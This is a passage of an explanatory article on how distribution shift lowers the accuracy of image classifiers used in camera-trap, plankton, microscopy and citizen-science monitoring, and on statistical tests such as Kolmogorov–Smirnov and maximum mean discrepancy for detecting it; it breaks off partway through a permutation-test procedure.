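# Image classifiers in monitoring systems: how changing inputs affect their accuracy, and how such changes are detected

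## How a monitoring classifier works and how its inputs can change

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Monitoring programmes use classifiers to sort pictures from cameras that run unattended for months, such as camera traps in nature reserves, underwater cameras in lakes, satellites that photograph land use, and inspection cameras over production lines. These cameras take far more pictures than people can look through. A developer trains the classifier on pictures that people have labelled, checks it on labelled pictures held back from training, and installs it. The classifier then stays the same while the pictures change. Lenses get dirty, operators move cameras to new sites, and species come and go with the seasons. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently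 when their inputs change. The classifier still returns a class for every picture, and its output may show no sign of a problem.

### From the camera to the count

Most camera traps take a picture when an infrared sensor reacts to something warm and moving. *Toward Precision Biodiversity Detection* lists moving vegetation, sudden changes of light and thermal interference among the causes of false triggers, which produce large numbers of empty frames. Other cameras take pictures on a schedule. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) studied one such camera, which photographs plankton in the Swiss lake Greifensee, in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*. It takes one picture a second for ten minutes of every hour. The researchers kept one picture in six to avoid recording the same organism repeatedly.

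A second program, the detector, then finds the object and draws a box around it. Wildlife projects usually use MegaDetector, which labels objects only as "animal", "person" or "vehicle". *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) notes that anyone who wants species names has to add a classifier. The operator chooses a confidence threshold, and boxes that score below it are ignored. In *A Machine Learning Application to Camera‐Traps*, the researchers set the threshold at 0.8 and treated every image without a box above it as blank. The detector can miss small or half-hidden animals, which then never reach the classifier, so the researchers checked a random subset by hand.

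*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes the remaining steps in Trap Tracker RT, open-source software that conservation groups run on their own computers. With DeepFaune-SSA, a model for 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal, the software cuts out a square around the box marking each animal, adds a margin of 20% of the box's longer side, and passes the crop to the classifier at 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier is built on DINOv3, a foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. The network turns the crop into a list of numbers, called a representation. A final layer converts that list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

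Monitoring systems use the labels for different purposes, for example to estimate abundance or to raise alarms. *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* notes that ecologists typically process pictures weekly or monthly, whereas a polar bear in a town has to be detected within a few seconds if anyone is to intervene. The simplest way to estimate abundance, called "classify and count", is to run the classifier over every picture and add up the labels. For alarms, Trap Tracker RT sends an e-mail when a species on the operator's watch-list appears with a confidence of at least 0.50, the default setting. In bench tests, the e-mail left about six seconds after the upload finished. At one Kenyan site, which uses a simpler single-stage model, an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well that the project shares with the local community. A mistaken elephant label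 can therefore open the valve before anyone has looked at the picture.

Training fixes the network's weights, the list of classes, and the size and margin of the crop. The thresholds stay at the values the operator set. If the detector finds an animal outside the 33 classes, the classifier still assigns it one of those classes.

The system itself can also change the classifier's inputs. An early version of Trap Tracker RT opened a slow upload one second after it began, found no animal in the partial file, and sent no alert. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a British wildlife classifier trained mainly on crops from the detector's own boxes instead of hand-drawn ones, so that the training crops would match those in use. Installing a different detector later may therefore weaken this match, even if the camera and animals stay the same.

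### Kinds of shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its true class. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of meeting a particular image together with a particular class, and it splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(y) is how often each class occurs, and P(x|y) is how images of a given class look. Distribution shift means that P(x,y) differs between training and deployment. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed this definition under the name "dataset shift" in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, after finding at least half a dozen names for the same idea.

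**Class-frequency shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. During an algal bloom, for example, one class may fill most of the frames for a week, but the organisms in each class still look as they did in the training set. Researchers also call this label shift, prior shift or prior probability shift, and Chen and colleagues call it distributional shift.

**Appearance shift** is a change in P(x|y). For example, water fleas look different in images when the water turns cloudy, a film grows on the lens, or scarce nutrients alter the shape of the species. Chen and colleagues call this compositional shift. A new scanner has the same effect in medical imaging, where *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the term conditional shift.

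The other two terms come from splitting the joint distribution the opposite way, as P(y|x) P(x). **Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the overall mix of images, while P(y|x), the probability of each class given the image, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. **Concept shift** is a change in the meaning of the labels, so that the same image now belongs to a different class. Suppose a factory tightens its limit for scratches. The parts and photographs are the same as last month, but some parts that used to pass are now defective. Unlabelled photographs would not reveal this change, and a classifier can learn the new limit only from new labels.

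These categories overlap, which causes confusion. Night-time pictures change both P(x) and how every class looks, so they can be described as either covariate shift or appearance shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), for instance, classifies a damaged sensor or a change in a camera's lighting as covariate shift, while assuming that P(x|y) changes too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the features cause the class. In most monitoring, the class causes the features, since the animal produces the picture. For such problems, they use "concept shift" to mean a change in P(x|y) with P(y) constant, which includes the effect of a dirty lens.

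*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, states that class-frequency shift and covariate shift can occur together only if the image completely determines the class. A new mix of species then changes P(x) but not P(y|x). Real pictures are often ambiguous. Consider a blurred crop that class A and class B are equally likely to produce. Where A outnumbers B by nine to one, the probability that the crop shows B is 10%. Where the two are equally common, it is 50%. A classifier's confidence therefore depends on the class frequencies in its training set, and can be wrong where the frequencies differ, even if every class looks the same.

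The type of shift also depends on how finely the classes are divided. Plankton researchers often merge many species into one broad class. If one of those species multiplies, the class becomes more frequent and its typical appearance changes. If each species had its own label, only the class frequencies would change, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* observes. In field data, the two shifts seldom occur separately. Chen and colleagues found that they tended to increase together from one sampling day to another, and suggest that a bloom changes the proportions of the species and also brings more variety of form.

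### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers commonly split one labelled collection of images at random, train a classifier on one part and test it on another. Chen and colleagues put 80% of their images into training, 5% into validation (for choosing between models) and 15% into the test set, keeping the proportion of each class the same in all three. Accuracy on such a test set is in-dataset accuracy. Deployment accuracy is accuracy on the images the system receives in use, which come from other places, days or instruments.

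Randomly dividing the labelled images makes the training and test sets alike in everything that could later change. Their class frequencies match, and they contain about the same proportions of images from clean and dirty lenses, summer and winter, and day and night. The same people also labelled both sets by the same rules. The test can therefore show that the classifier works on new images from the same distribution, but its result would be the same whether or not next year's lake resembled this year's. One of the plankton classifiers scored 92% on test images from its own dataset and 77% on images from days outside that dataset.

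Errors in collecting the images also carry over to the test set when the collection is split. People search harder for rare species, throw away junk images, and drop pictures they cannot identify, so the collection differs from the raw camera stream. Machine learning collections also often have the same number of images for every class, although classes rarely occur equally often in nature.

Camera traps add a further difficulty because many of them take pictures in bursts. The frames of a burst share one species label, according to *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), and consecutive frames can be nearly identical. A random split can put frames from the same burst in both the training and test sets, so the network is partly tested on pictures almost identical to those it was trained on. Splitting by camera prevents this, and the DeepFaune-SSA training data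 are split this way. Fergus argues that operators need results from sites outside the training data before they rely on a model. Separating images by time can serve the same purpose. Chen and colleagues labelled images from ten separate days, and *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) keeps each camera's pictures in chronological order.

### A worked example

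Suppose that a classifier is right on 95% of the images of class A and 70% of those of class B. Its accuracy is the average of these two rates, weighted by how common each class is:

accuracy = P(A) × 0.95 + P(B) × 0.70

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the per-class rates, here 82.5%, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Chen and colleagues call it macro-averaged recall. The table shows how the classifier performs after a change in the class mix and a change in how B looks.

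| Situation | Mix A:B | Right on A | Right on B | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 90:10 | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| B becomes common | 50:50 | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| B becomes common and looks different | 50:50 | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| B looks different, mix as in the test set | 90:10 | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |

When B becomes common, accuracy falls by ten points even though the images look the same as before. Balanced accuracy doesn't change, because the classifier is just as good at each class. It falls only when the classifier gets worse at B. The last row should worry an operator most, because a serious loss of accuracy on the rare class lowers balanced accuracy by ten points but ordinary accuracy by only two, which is easy to attribute to chance.

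Chen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to diagnose a loss of accuracy. They combine the per-class rates from the test set with the class frequencies found in deployment to calculate the accuracy expected if only the frequencies had changed. In the third row, the expected accuracy is 82.5% and the measured accuracy is 72.5%, so the new mix cannot explain the whole loss. Measured accuracy in the lake was also systematically below the expected value, and they attribute most of the loss to changes in appearance. However, the check does not assign each change a fixed share of the loss. The poorer recognition of B lowers accuracy by ten points at a 50:50 mix and by two at 90:10, so its share of the twenty-point fall depends on which change is counted first.

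Measuring balanced accuracy reliably requires enough labelled images from deployment in every class. With ten labelled images of B, one more misclassified image of B lowers balanced accuracy in this example by five points.

The effect on counts can be larger than the effect on accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 images and every misclassified image is assigned to the other class. The test mix has 100 images of B and 900 of A. The classifier correctly labels 70 of the B images and mislabels 45 of the A images as B, so it counts 115 images of B. With 500 images of each class, it counts 375 of B, and once B also looks different, it counts 275. The classifier has gone from overcounting B by 15% to undercounting it by 45%.

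### Representations and reduced features

A colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Hardly any of them means much alone, and most change if the animal stands a little further to the left. A representation is a shorter list of numbers which, after good training, are similar for pictures of similar things, wherever the animal stands in the frame. These numbers come from the inner layers of a network and usually have no names. Researchers can also define features by hand, as Chen and colleagues did with 67 descriptors of size, shape, colour and similar properties. Such features are easier to interpret, but it is hard to know which ones to include. The choice of representation also affects which changes in the images can be detected. A film on the lens may change one representation strongly and another hardly at all, and someone who monitors only the second will not notice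 the film.

Dimensionality reduction shortens the list again, to a set of reduced features. The best-known method, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the images differ most and keeps the first few. Other methods mix the features at random or train a small network to compress them. A monitoring system has to store a reference set, usually images from training or validation, and compare it with each incoming batch of unlabelled images from the field. Shorter lists take less space and time, but the more important reason for reduction is statistical. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the standard kernel tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution scale badly with the number of images and lose power as the number of features grows. For several of their methods, they cut each image to 32 numbers before testing. Many different images share the same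 reduced features, so in principle the images could shift while the reduced features stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that this is very unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately. Reduction can also harm classification, because a method that keeps the largest differences may discard a detail that varies little across the whole collection but distinguishes two species.

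## How much accuracy is lost at new sites, at later dates and with new instruments

Published accuracy losses range from about two percentage points to more than forty. They vary partly because different things changed between the training and test images, and partly because each test design includes some changes and excludes others.

### How researchers set up the test

To measure accuracy at new sites, researchers set aside every image from some of the cameras, train the classifier on images from the rest, and test it on the ones they set aside. The score reflects everything that differs between cameras, including the background, the light, the camera angle, the distance at which animals pass, and the species present. A low score means that the classifier does not transfer well to new cameras, but researchers can't tell from the score which of these differences is responsible.

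To measure the accuracy lost at later dates, researchers train a classifier on images taken up to a certain day and test it on images taken afterwards. If the camera has stayed in place, the scenery is roughly constant, so a loss is probably due to the season, wear on the instrument, or changes in the species or their appearance. If the cameras have moved, the test doesn't separate the effects of time and place. In WILDS (2021), a collection of benchmark datasets for distribution shift, the iWildCam task tests classifiers on images from camera traps not used in training. The FMoW task, in which a classifier identifies the use of land or buildings in satellite images, tests them on images from later years.

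Both designs usually rely on collections that somebody has already tidied. To avoid this, researchers can pick deployment days at random and label whatever the camera recorded, including dirt and objects that nobody can identify. The class frequencies are then those of real use, so the researchers can calculate how much accuracy would be lost if only the class mix changed. However, the labelling takes up experts' time, and a few thousand labels contain very few examples of rare classes.

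Whatever the study design, the images from the new site may also be harder, in which case even a classifier trained there would do badly. Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues address this in *DivShift* by training one model on each side of a split and testing both models on both sides. If the local model does no better on the new site's images than the imported one, a mismatch between training and deployment is not the main problem.

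### New camera sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a classifier reached 79% accuracy at camera locations that were in its training data and 59% at other locations in the same dataset, according to *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, Bischoff and colleagues, 2023). Norman and colleagues also cite a 2020 study with 95.6% accuracy at known locations and 68.7% at new ones, and a 2019 study in which accuracy fell from 97.6% to 82% on a dataset from elsewhere. Classifiers trained on the large Snapshot Serengeti collection from Tanzania reach only 60–70% in other African ecosystems, according to the review *From pixels to conservation*, although one such classifier scored 96.6% on the Serengeti images. The 2018, 2019 and 2020 studies tested older networks, so their results are weak evidence of how a current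 model would score.

Norman and colleagues tried to measure how much of the accuracy loss comes from the camera's position and how much from the habitat. They used images from a survey in Malaysian Borneo, where logging had disturbed the forest to different degrees. The survey team had graded each camera's surroundings on a five-step scale from undisturbed forest to open ground. Each trigger produced a burst of ten frames, and the researchers never split a burst between the training and test sets.

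They report most results as F1 scores. For each class, precision is the share of the images given that label that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's images that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the previous section's worked example, the classifier labelled 115 images as B, 70 of them correctly. Its precision for B was 61%, its recall 70%, and its F1 0.65. Like balanced accuracy, F1 averaged over the classes gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

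When the network was trained on one habitat, its mean F1 was 0.77 on test images from the same cameras, 0.32 on images from new cameras in the same habitat, and 0.27 on images from new cameras in a different habitat. Most of the drop came from the change of camera, and the change of habitat added a little. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers selected the 14 classes separately for the two kinds of split. But the drop is large enough to show that a random split can overstate accuracy on new cameras even when it keeps bursts together. The network can still learn the scenery in front of each camera and which species tend to appear there.

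They then varied the number of habitats in the training set while keeping the number of training images fixed, and repeated the experiment with images that MegaDetector had cropped around the animal. The table gives the mean F1 at cameras outside the training data.

| Habitats in training | Habitat of the test images | Whole images | Cropped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Not in training | 0.27 | 0.62 |
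| Four | Not in training | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| All five | In training | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Using more varied training images improved accuracy without adding more images. Cropping the images around the animal helped much more. It raised F1 from roughly 0.75 to 0.87 at cameras included in the training data, and from 0.47 to 0.77 at new cameras. The much larger gain at new cameras suggests that the network had been relying on the scenery, most of which cropping removes. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the input image, so the gain is not all due to removing the background.

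To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left out of the table any images in which the detector missed the animal. Most of these showed an animal entering or leaving the frame, with only a leg or tail visible. Counting them as errors lowered the accuracy of the network trained on crops by five points. The network trained on whole images lost only one point, since it could still try to classify them. A project that adds a detector has to crop both its training and deployment images, because networks trained on crops did badly on whole pictures.

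The systematic review *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* describes an "open conflict" between studies that found steep losses at new locations and studies in which classifiers trained on many sites transferred acceptably. The Borneo results may help to explain this disagreement, because both findings came from one survey, depending on how varied the training set was and whether the network saw the whole scene. Even the best arrangement there had an F1 of only 0.77 at new cameras, compared with 0.87 at known ones.

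### One camera in a Swiss lake

Chen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in a setting where as little as possible had changed. Their collection has 29,499 labelled plankton images from Greifensee in 35 classes. Most classes are kinds of zooplankton, and others hold dirt, fish and objects that the taxonomists could not identify. The collection extends an earlier one of 17,943 images from the same camera. The best models in *Deep Learning Classification of Lake Zooplankton* (Kyathanahally, Hardeman and colleagues, 2021) reached 98% in-dataset accuracy on the earlier collection. Chen and colleagues added more junk images to bring the share of junk closer to that of an ordinary day.

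The images from the ten test days came from the same camera as the training images, at the same station and the same depth of three metres. The training images have a two-year gap, and the researchers chose the test days from within it so that ageing of the camera would not dominate the result. They also avoided algal blooms, which would have filled the test with a few classes. For each day they took images from five hours spread over day and night, and labelled at most 1,000 of them. The study therefore tests ordinary variation from day to day. The researchers expect larger losses years after the last training image, or after a change of lake or camera, but the study did not measure these cases.

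The accuracy of the classifier from the previous section, a small and fast network called MobileNet, nevertheless fell from 92% in-dataset to 77% on the ten days. Results also differed widely between days. On one day, most images showed filaments, which the network recognises well, so its accuracy was high although its average F1 was low. Recognition of nauplius, the larval stage of small crustaceans, barely changed, while recognition of the copepod *Eudiaptomus* clearly got worse and recognition of the "unknown" class fell most. Merging similar classes into broader ones raised the scores but did not remove the drop.

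#### Measuring the two shifts

Worse pictures would be the simplest explanation for the drop in accuracy on the test days, but they don't seem to be the cause. The researchers measured how often organisms were cut off at the edge of the frame and how blurred the images were, and both measures were about the same in the training collection and on the test days.

They then measured each kind of shift separately. They measured class-frequency shift as one minus the scalar product of the two lists of class frequencies, scaled so that the result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the lists have no class in common.

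Appearance shift was harder to measure, because it requires comparing images class by class. The researchers described each image with their 67 hand-made features, put the features on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to obtain uncorrelated components, keeping enough of them to cover 95% of the variance. For each component they sorted the images of a class into bins and compared the training images with the test images using the Hellinger distance:

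D = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ is the share of the training images in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of the test images. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If there are only two bins, and the training images divide 50:50 between them and the test images 80:20, the distance is about 0.23. Averaging the distances over the components gives a distance for each class, and averaging these over the classes gives one for the day.

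Days and classes with a larger distance tended to show a larger fall in F1. The Hellinger distance tracked the fall better than the Wasserstein distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Small samples may explain some of this relationship. When a class has only a dozen images on a given day, its bins differ from the training bins by chance, which inflates the distance, and its F1 also tends to be low. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and excluded classes with fewer than ten images on the test days from most of these calculations.

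The previous section's comparison with expected accuracy is better evidence that appearance shift accounts for most of the lost accuracy. The gap between expected and measured accuracy was about as large as the whole drop from the in-dataset test to deployment, so the change in the mix explains little of that drop.

The plankton themselves may not have changed. If the people who built the training collection discarded doubtful specimens, each class would contain clearer examples in training than on the unselected test days, and the calculation would count that difference as appearance shift. The poor result for the "unknown" class fits this explanation. A monitoring programme could reduce this part of the loss by adding complete, unselected days to its training set, even if the lake keeps changing.

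#### Which features mattered

To find out what had changed in the images, the researchers repeated the distance calculation for each of the 67 features and fitted a line relating the distance to the fall in F1. A steep line means that a small change in the feature goes with a large fall in F1. No single feature stood out, but the steepest lines were for features of colour, shape, size, blur and orientation, such as the spread of colour saturation and the angle at which the organism lay.

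These correlations cannot establish a cause, because they cover only ten days and many of the features overlap. For example, the spread of colour saturation was among the features most closely correlated with the loss, but standardising the colour channels of every image using the mean and spread of the training set did not improve accuracy on the test days.

They also tested whether the distance could predict the loss on a new day without any labels. Because the classes are then unknown, all images have to be compared together. In the main text they describe the results as reasonable for F1 but not for accuracy. In the appendix they conclude, more cautiously, that neither F1 nor accuracy is related to the distance closely enough for a confident estimate.

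#### Which remedies worked

Like the colour correction, statistical corrections of the species counts failed. They did no better than adding up the labels. These corrections assume that the classifier's error rates are the same in deployment as in the test, so one would expect them to fail if appearance had shifted.

Four changes helped. The researchers replaced MobileNet with BEiT, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained on copies of the images altered in colour, blur, size, shape and perspective, which they chose to match the features in the analysis above. They trained three copies of the network from different starting points and combined their confidences with a geometric mean, so that a low score from any one network counts heavily against a class. Finally, they showed each new image to the networks at four rotations and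 averaged the answers. The table gives the results for BEiT on the ten days combined.

| Version of BEiT | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 78.2% | 0.67 |
| With targeted alterations in training | 79.3% | 0.72 |
| With four rotations at prediction | 79.5% | 0.70 |
| With three networks combined | 82.1% | 0.70 |
| With all three additions | 82.9% | 0.76 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from combining three networks. The targeted alterations do more for average F1, and therefore for the rarer classes. The different schemes for altering images scored about the same on the in-dataset test and differed only on the deployment days, so the in-dataset test alone would not have shown the value of the targeted alterations.

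Most of the remaining errors are confusions between "rotifers" and "unknown", two classes that each contain many different things. Some of these may not be errors, since an object the taxonomists could not identify may well be a rotifer.

The researchers caution that the final figure of 83% is a validation result, because they used the same ten days to choose the network and the additions. Accuracy on other days could be lower. The rise from 77% to 83% recovers less than half of the fifteen points that MobileNet lost. An operator can get more reliable labels by leaving doubtful images unclassified. When the researchers accepted only labels with a confidence above 0.9, average precision rose from 78% to 92%, but the system classified only 63% of the images.

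### Standardised slides and different laboratories

Losses can be much smaller when people control how they prepare and photograph specimens. In *Deep learning-based diatom taxonomy on virtual slides*, Kloster, Langenkämper and colleagues (2020) studied diatoms, microscopic algae with glass-like shells, from two Southern Ocean expeditions that followed roughly the same route in the summers of 2011–12 and 2016–17. Both times the team cleaned the shells with acid, mounted them in the same resin and scanned them with the same microscope system. Only the software that joined the microscope fields into one large image had changed.

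The researchers trained on one expedition and tested on the other, using 3,319 specimens from ten classes. They put the loss at about two points of F1. With the background around each shell masked out, F1 averaged 0.985 within an expedition and 0.96 across expeditions, a loss of 2.5 points. With the background left in, it fell from 0.965 to 0.92, a loss of 4.5 points. Removing the background reduced the loss, as it did in the Borneo forest, although the effect was much smaller on these clean slides. The comparison may slightly understate the loss, because the networks tested across expeditions had trained on 80% of an expedition's images and those tested within one on only 60%.

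The five years between the expeditions therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. But the team included only classes with at least 40 specimens from each voyage, which excluded new and very rare species. They also left out objects that the joining software had badly distorted. These conditions cannot be met with a field camera, so the result is best read as a sign of what standardisation can achieve.

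In *MalariaNet*, a study of software that finds malaria parasites in blood cells, the researchers took models trained on images from one source and tested them, without further training, on 5,452 cells from another laboratory. All the models performed much worse. The second laboratory had used a different stain and scanner, but its samples also contained a different species of parasite. This test alone cannot separate the effect of the stain and scanner from that of the species, so the researchers added another test with the same species from a different laboratory. Anyone replacing a field camera can avoid this problem by running the old and new cameras side by side for a while, so that both record the same animals on the same days. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the equipment.

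### Photographs by volunteers

Sierra and colleagues studied a much larger collection of about 7.3 million plant photographs that volunteers along the west coast of North America had uploaded to the website iNaturalist. Volunteers tend to photograph attractive species, in accessible places and at weekends. The researchers split the photographs by related factors, such as state, degree of human disturbance and how active the photographer was. They then compared the loss of accuracy across each split with the difference in class frequencies.

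The researchers measured the difference in species frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical mixes of species and 1 for mixes with no species in common. They then subtracted the small distance that exists even between training and test images from the same side of a split. They called a bias weak if the accuracy lost, as a fraction of 1, was smaller than the result. Every bias was weak by this standard, and they conclude that the biases hurt accuracy less than the shift in labels would suggest.

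| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in class frequencies | Change in accuracy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Washington | 0.28 | −8.9 points |
| California | Baja California Sur | 0.88 | −39.9 points |
| Disturbed land | Wilderness | 0.72 | −11.3 points |
| Occasional photographers | Active photographers | 0.27 | −23.1 points |
| Active photographers | Occasional photographers | 0.33 | +4.9 points |

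The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the distance between two lists of species frequencies and a loss of accuracy are different quantities that need not be equal. A classifier that recognised every species equally well would lose no accuracy when the mix of species changed, however large the distance. A loss of nearly forty points is also serious in practice, even if the distance is 0.88.

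Moving from occasional to active photographers reduced accuracy far more than moving from British Columbia to Washington, though the species mix changed by about the same amount. The size of a change in class frequencies is therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose when models trained on active photographers' images were tested on occasional photographers' images, so the latter were in some sense easier to classify. Sierra and colleagues attribute the weakness of models trained on occasional photographers' images to lower image quality, but the active photographers had also supplied about three times as many images and covered more species. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot identify the cause of a loss.

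A large training set from elsewhere can give better accuracy than a much smaller local one, except for species that the large set hardly contains. In the wilderness, the model trained on disturbed land recognised 66.5% of the images of frequent species, averaged over those species, while the model trained in the wilderness recognised 34.8%. The wilderness model had far fewer photographs to learn from, about 140,000 against 6.6 million before the researchers removed those without a verified identification. It did better only on the rarest species, with 18.1% against 10.8%.

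The researchers tested only on species present in the training images, so the figures leave out the errors that new species would cause. They also split the collection by photograph, and volunteers often upload several photographs of the same plant. Near-copies in the training and test sets may have raised the scores under the training conditions and so exaggerated the losses.

### Whether benchmark results carry over

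In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, published in PLOS Biology in March 2026, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that claims about transfer go beyond the evidence, and warn that such misleading claims hinder reliable evaluation. In a University of Exeter press statement about the article, *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, O'Shea-Wheller says that benchmarks "do not reliably indicate the true ability of AI models". He gives the example of a model that identifies cats in stock photographs. It will do well on other stock photographs, but this is little evidence that it can find cats in the wild. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that the only reliable way to evaluate a model is to test it in its intended use.

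In-dataset scores can clearly overstate the level of accuracy by a wide margin. The same plankton network scored 92% in-dataset and 77% outside it, and the F1 for the same forest survey was 0.77 in-dataset and 0.32 outside it. Operators can't correct for this with a standard deduction because the loss varies too much. The diatom classifier lost about two points, while the California plant model lost forty.

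Most people who consult a benchmark also want to choose between models, which requires only that the benchmark rank them correctly. The evidence suggests that benchmarks do this better than they predict accuracy on new data. Sierra and colleagues trained two larger networks on photographs by occasional volunteers. On test images from the same group, a vision transformer scored 79.0% and a ResNet50, an older type of network, scored 71.1%. On images by active volunteers, both lost about 23 points, but the transformer still scored higher (55.9% against 48.4%). Chen and colleagues cite two studies from 2018 and 2019, by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, as evidence that models that are more accurate on test images from their original dataset also tend to be more accurate on new data.

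The ranking of models is less reliable when their scores are close. The training schemes for the plankton classifier scored similarly on the in-dataset test but differed in the lake, and no type of network was best on all ten days. Leaks between training and test data can also produce a false ranking. In *MalariaNet*, a ranking of models at a second laboratory did not hold once the researchers kept all the cells from one slide on the same side of the split during training.

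Scores on a benchmark of very different images are an even weaker guide. In the diatom study, VGG16, a network design from 2014, beat five newer designs by 9 to 23 points of F1, although most of them score higher on ImageNet, the general photograph collection on which all of them had trained. The comparison is not fully fair, because the researchers gave VGG16 an extra trainable layer that the newer networks lacked. But in this set-up, an operator who chose the network with the best ImageNet score would have got a lower F1 than with VGG16.

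O'Shea-Wheller and Murray are right that a project has to test a model on its own images before relying on its accuracy, but a large benchmark lead on similar images from sites outside the training data is still a reasonable basis for a shortlist. The project can then use labelled local images to choose a model and measure its actual accuracy. It need not label an enormous number. If a classifier is right on 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the margin of error from sampling is about 2.6 points either way at the usual 95% level, which is small enough to show that a score of 92% does not hold. The result covers only the period from which the images came, however. Accuracy in Greifensee varied strongly from day to day, so 100 images from each of ten days will usually give a better picture of a season than 1,000 from one day.

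## Statistical tests that compare incoming images with reference images

A labelled sample shows how accurate a classifier was on the days the images came from. Between labelling rounds, an operator has only unlabelled images but can still check whether they resemble the images used to train and test the classifier. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem, in which the task is to decide whether a reference set and an incoming batch were drawn from the same distribution.

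The null hypothesis is that the incoming and reference images come from the same distribution. A test reduces the two sets to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger the more the sets differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if nothing has changed. The operator fixes an error rate in advance, usually 5%, and raises an alarm if the p-value falls below it, so that at most 5% of tests on unchanged images end in a false alarm. The power of a test is the probability of an alarm when there really is a shift. With a small batch the power can be low, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. An alarm indicates only that the images differ, and the classifier may still be as accurate as before.

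### Comparing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single feature, such as brightness. Let F(z) be the share of reference images whose value is at most z, and G(z) the same share in the incoming batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|

If 40% of the reference images and 55% of the batch are darker than some level, D is at least 0.15. For n reference images, m incoming images and an error rate α, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds approximately

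D* = √(ln(2/α) / 2) × √((n + m) / (nm))

A representation has many features, and testing each of them at 5% would produce far too many false alarms. With 32 independent features and no shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of features, here 0.05/32, or about 0.16% for each. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because it holds however the features depend on one another. The price is a higher threshold:

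| Reference images | Incoming images | Threshold for one feature | Threshold for each of 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.192 | 0.267 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.086 | 0.120 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.043 | 0.060 |

With 500 incoming and 500 reference images, the correction raises the threshold from 0.086 to 0.120. If a feature follows a bell curve, the true gap reaches 0.086 when the average moves by about 0.22 standard deviations, and 0.120 when it moves by about 0.30. The test will usually miss much smaller moves. It can also miss changes that affect few images. If a film grows on the lens of one camera in twelve, and the batch mixes images from all twelve, only about 8% of the images change. The true gap then cannot exceed about 0.08 in any feature, however thick the film. Testing each camera separately avoids this dilution, but makes each batch smaller.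 Halving the threshold requires four times as many incoming and reference images. Enlarging only the reference set also helps, and is usually easier than waiting for more incoming images.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is simple and can detect any change in a feature's distribution if there are enough images, but *Comparison of two distributions*, part of an online statistics textbook, rates its power below that of the similar Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests. All three miss changes in how features are related. For example, the blurred images might once have been the dark ones and now be the bright ones, while the shares of dark and of blurred images stay the same. Each feature's distribution is then unchanged, so tests on single features cannot detect the shift.

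### Comparing all features at once

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of features. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two images. Rabanser and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two feature lists. The kernel is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and researchers commonly set it from the median distance between images. The statistic combines three averages over pairs of different images:

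MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. How far from zero it can stray by chance depends on the data, so the threshold comes from a permutation test:

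1. Calculate MMD² for the real reference set and batch.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Calculate MMD² for the shuffled sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999 times.
5. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles with an MMD² at least as large as the real one, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.

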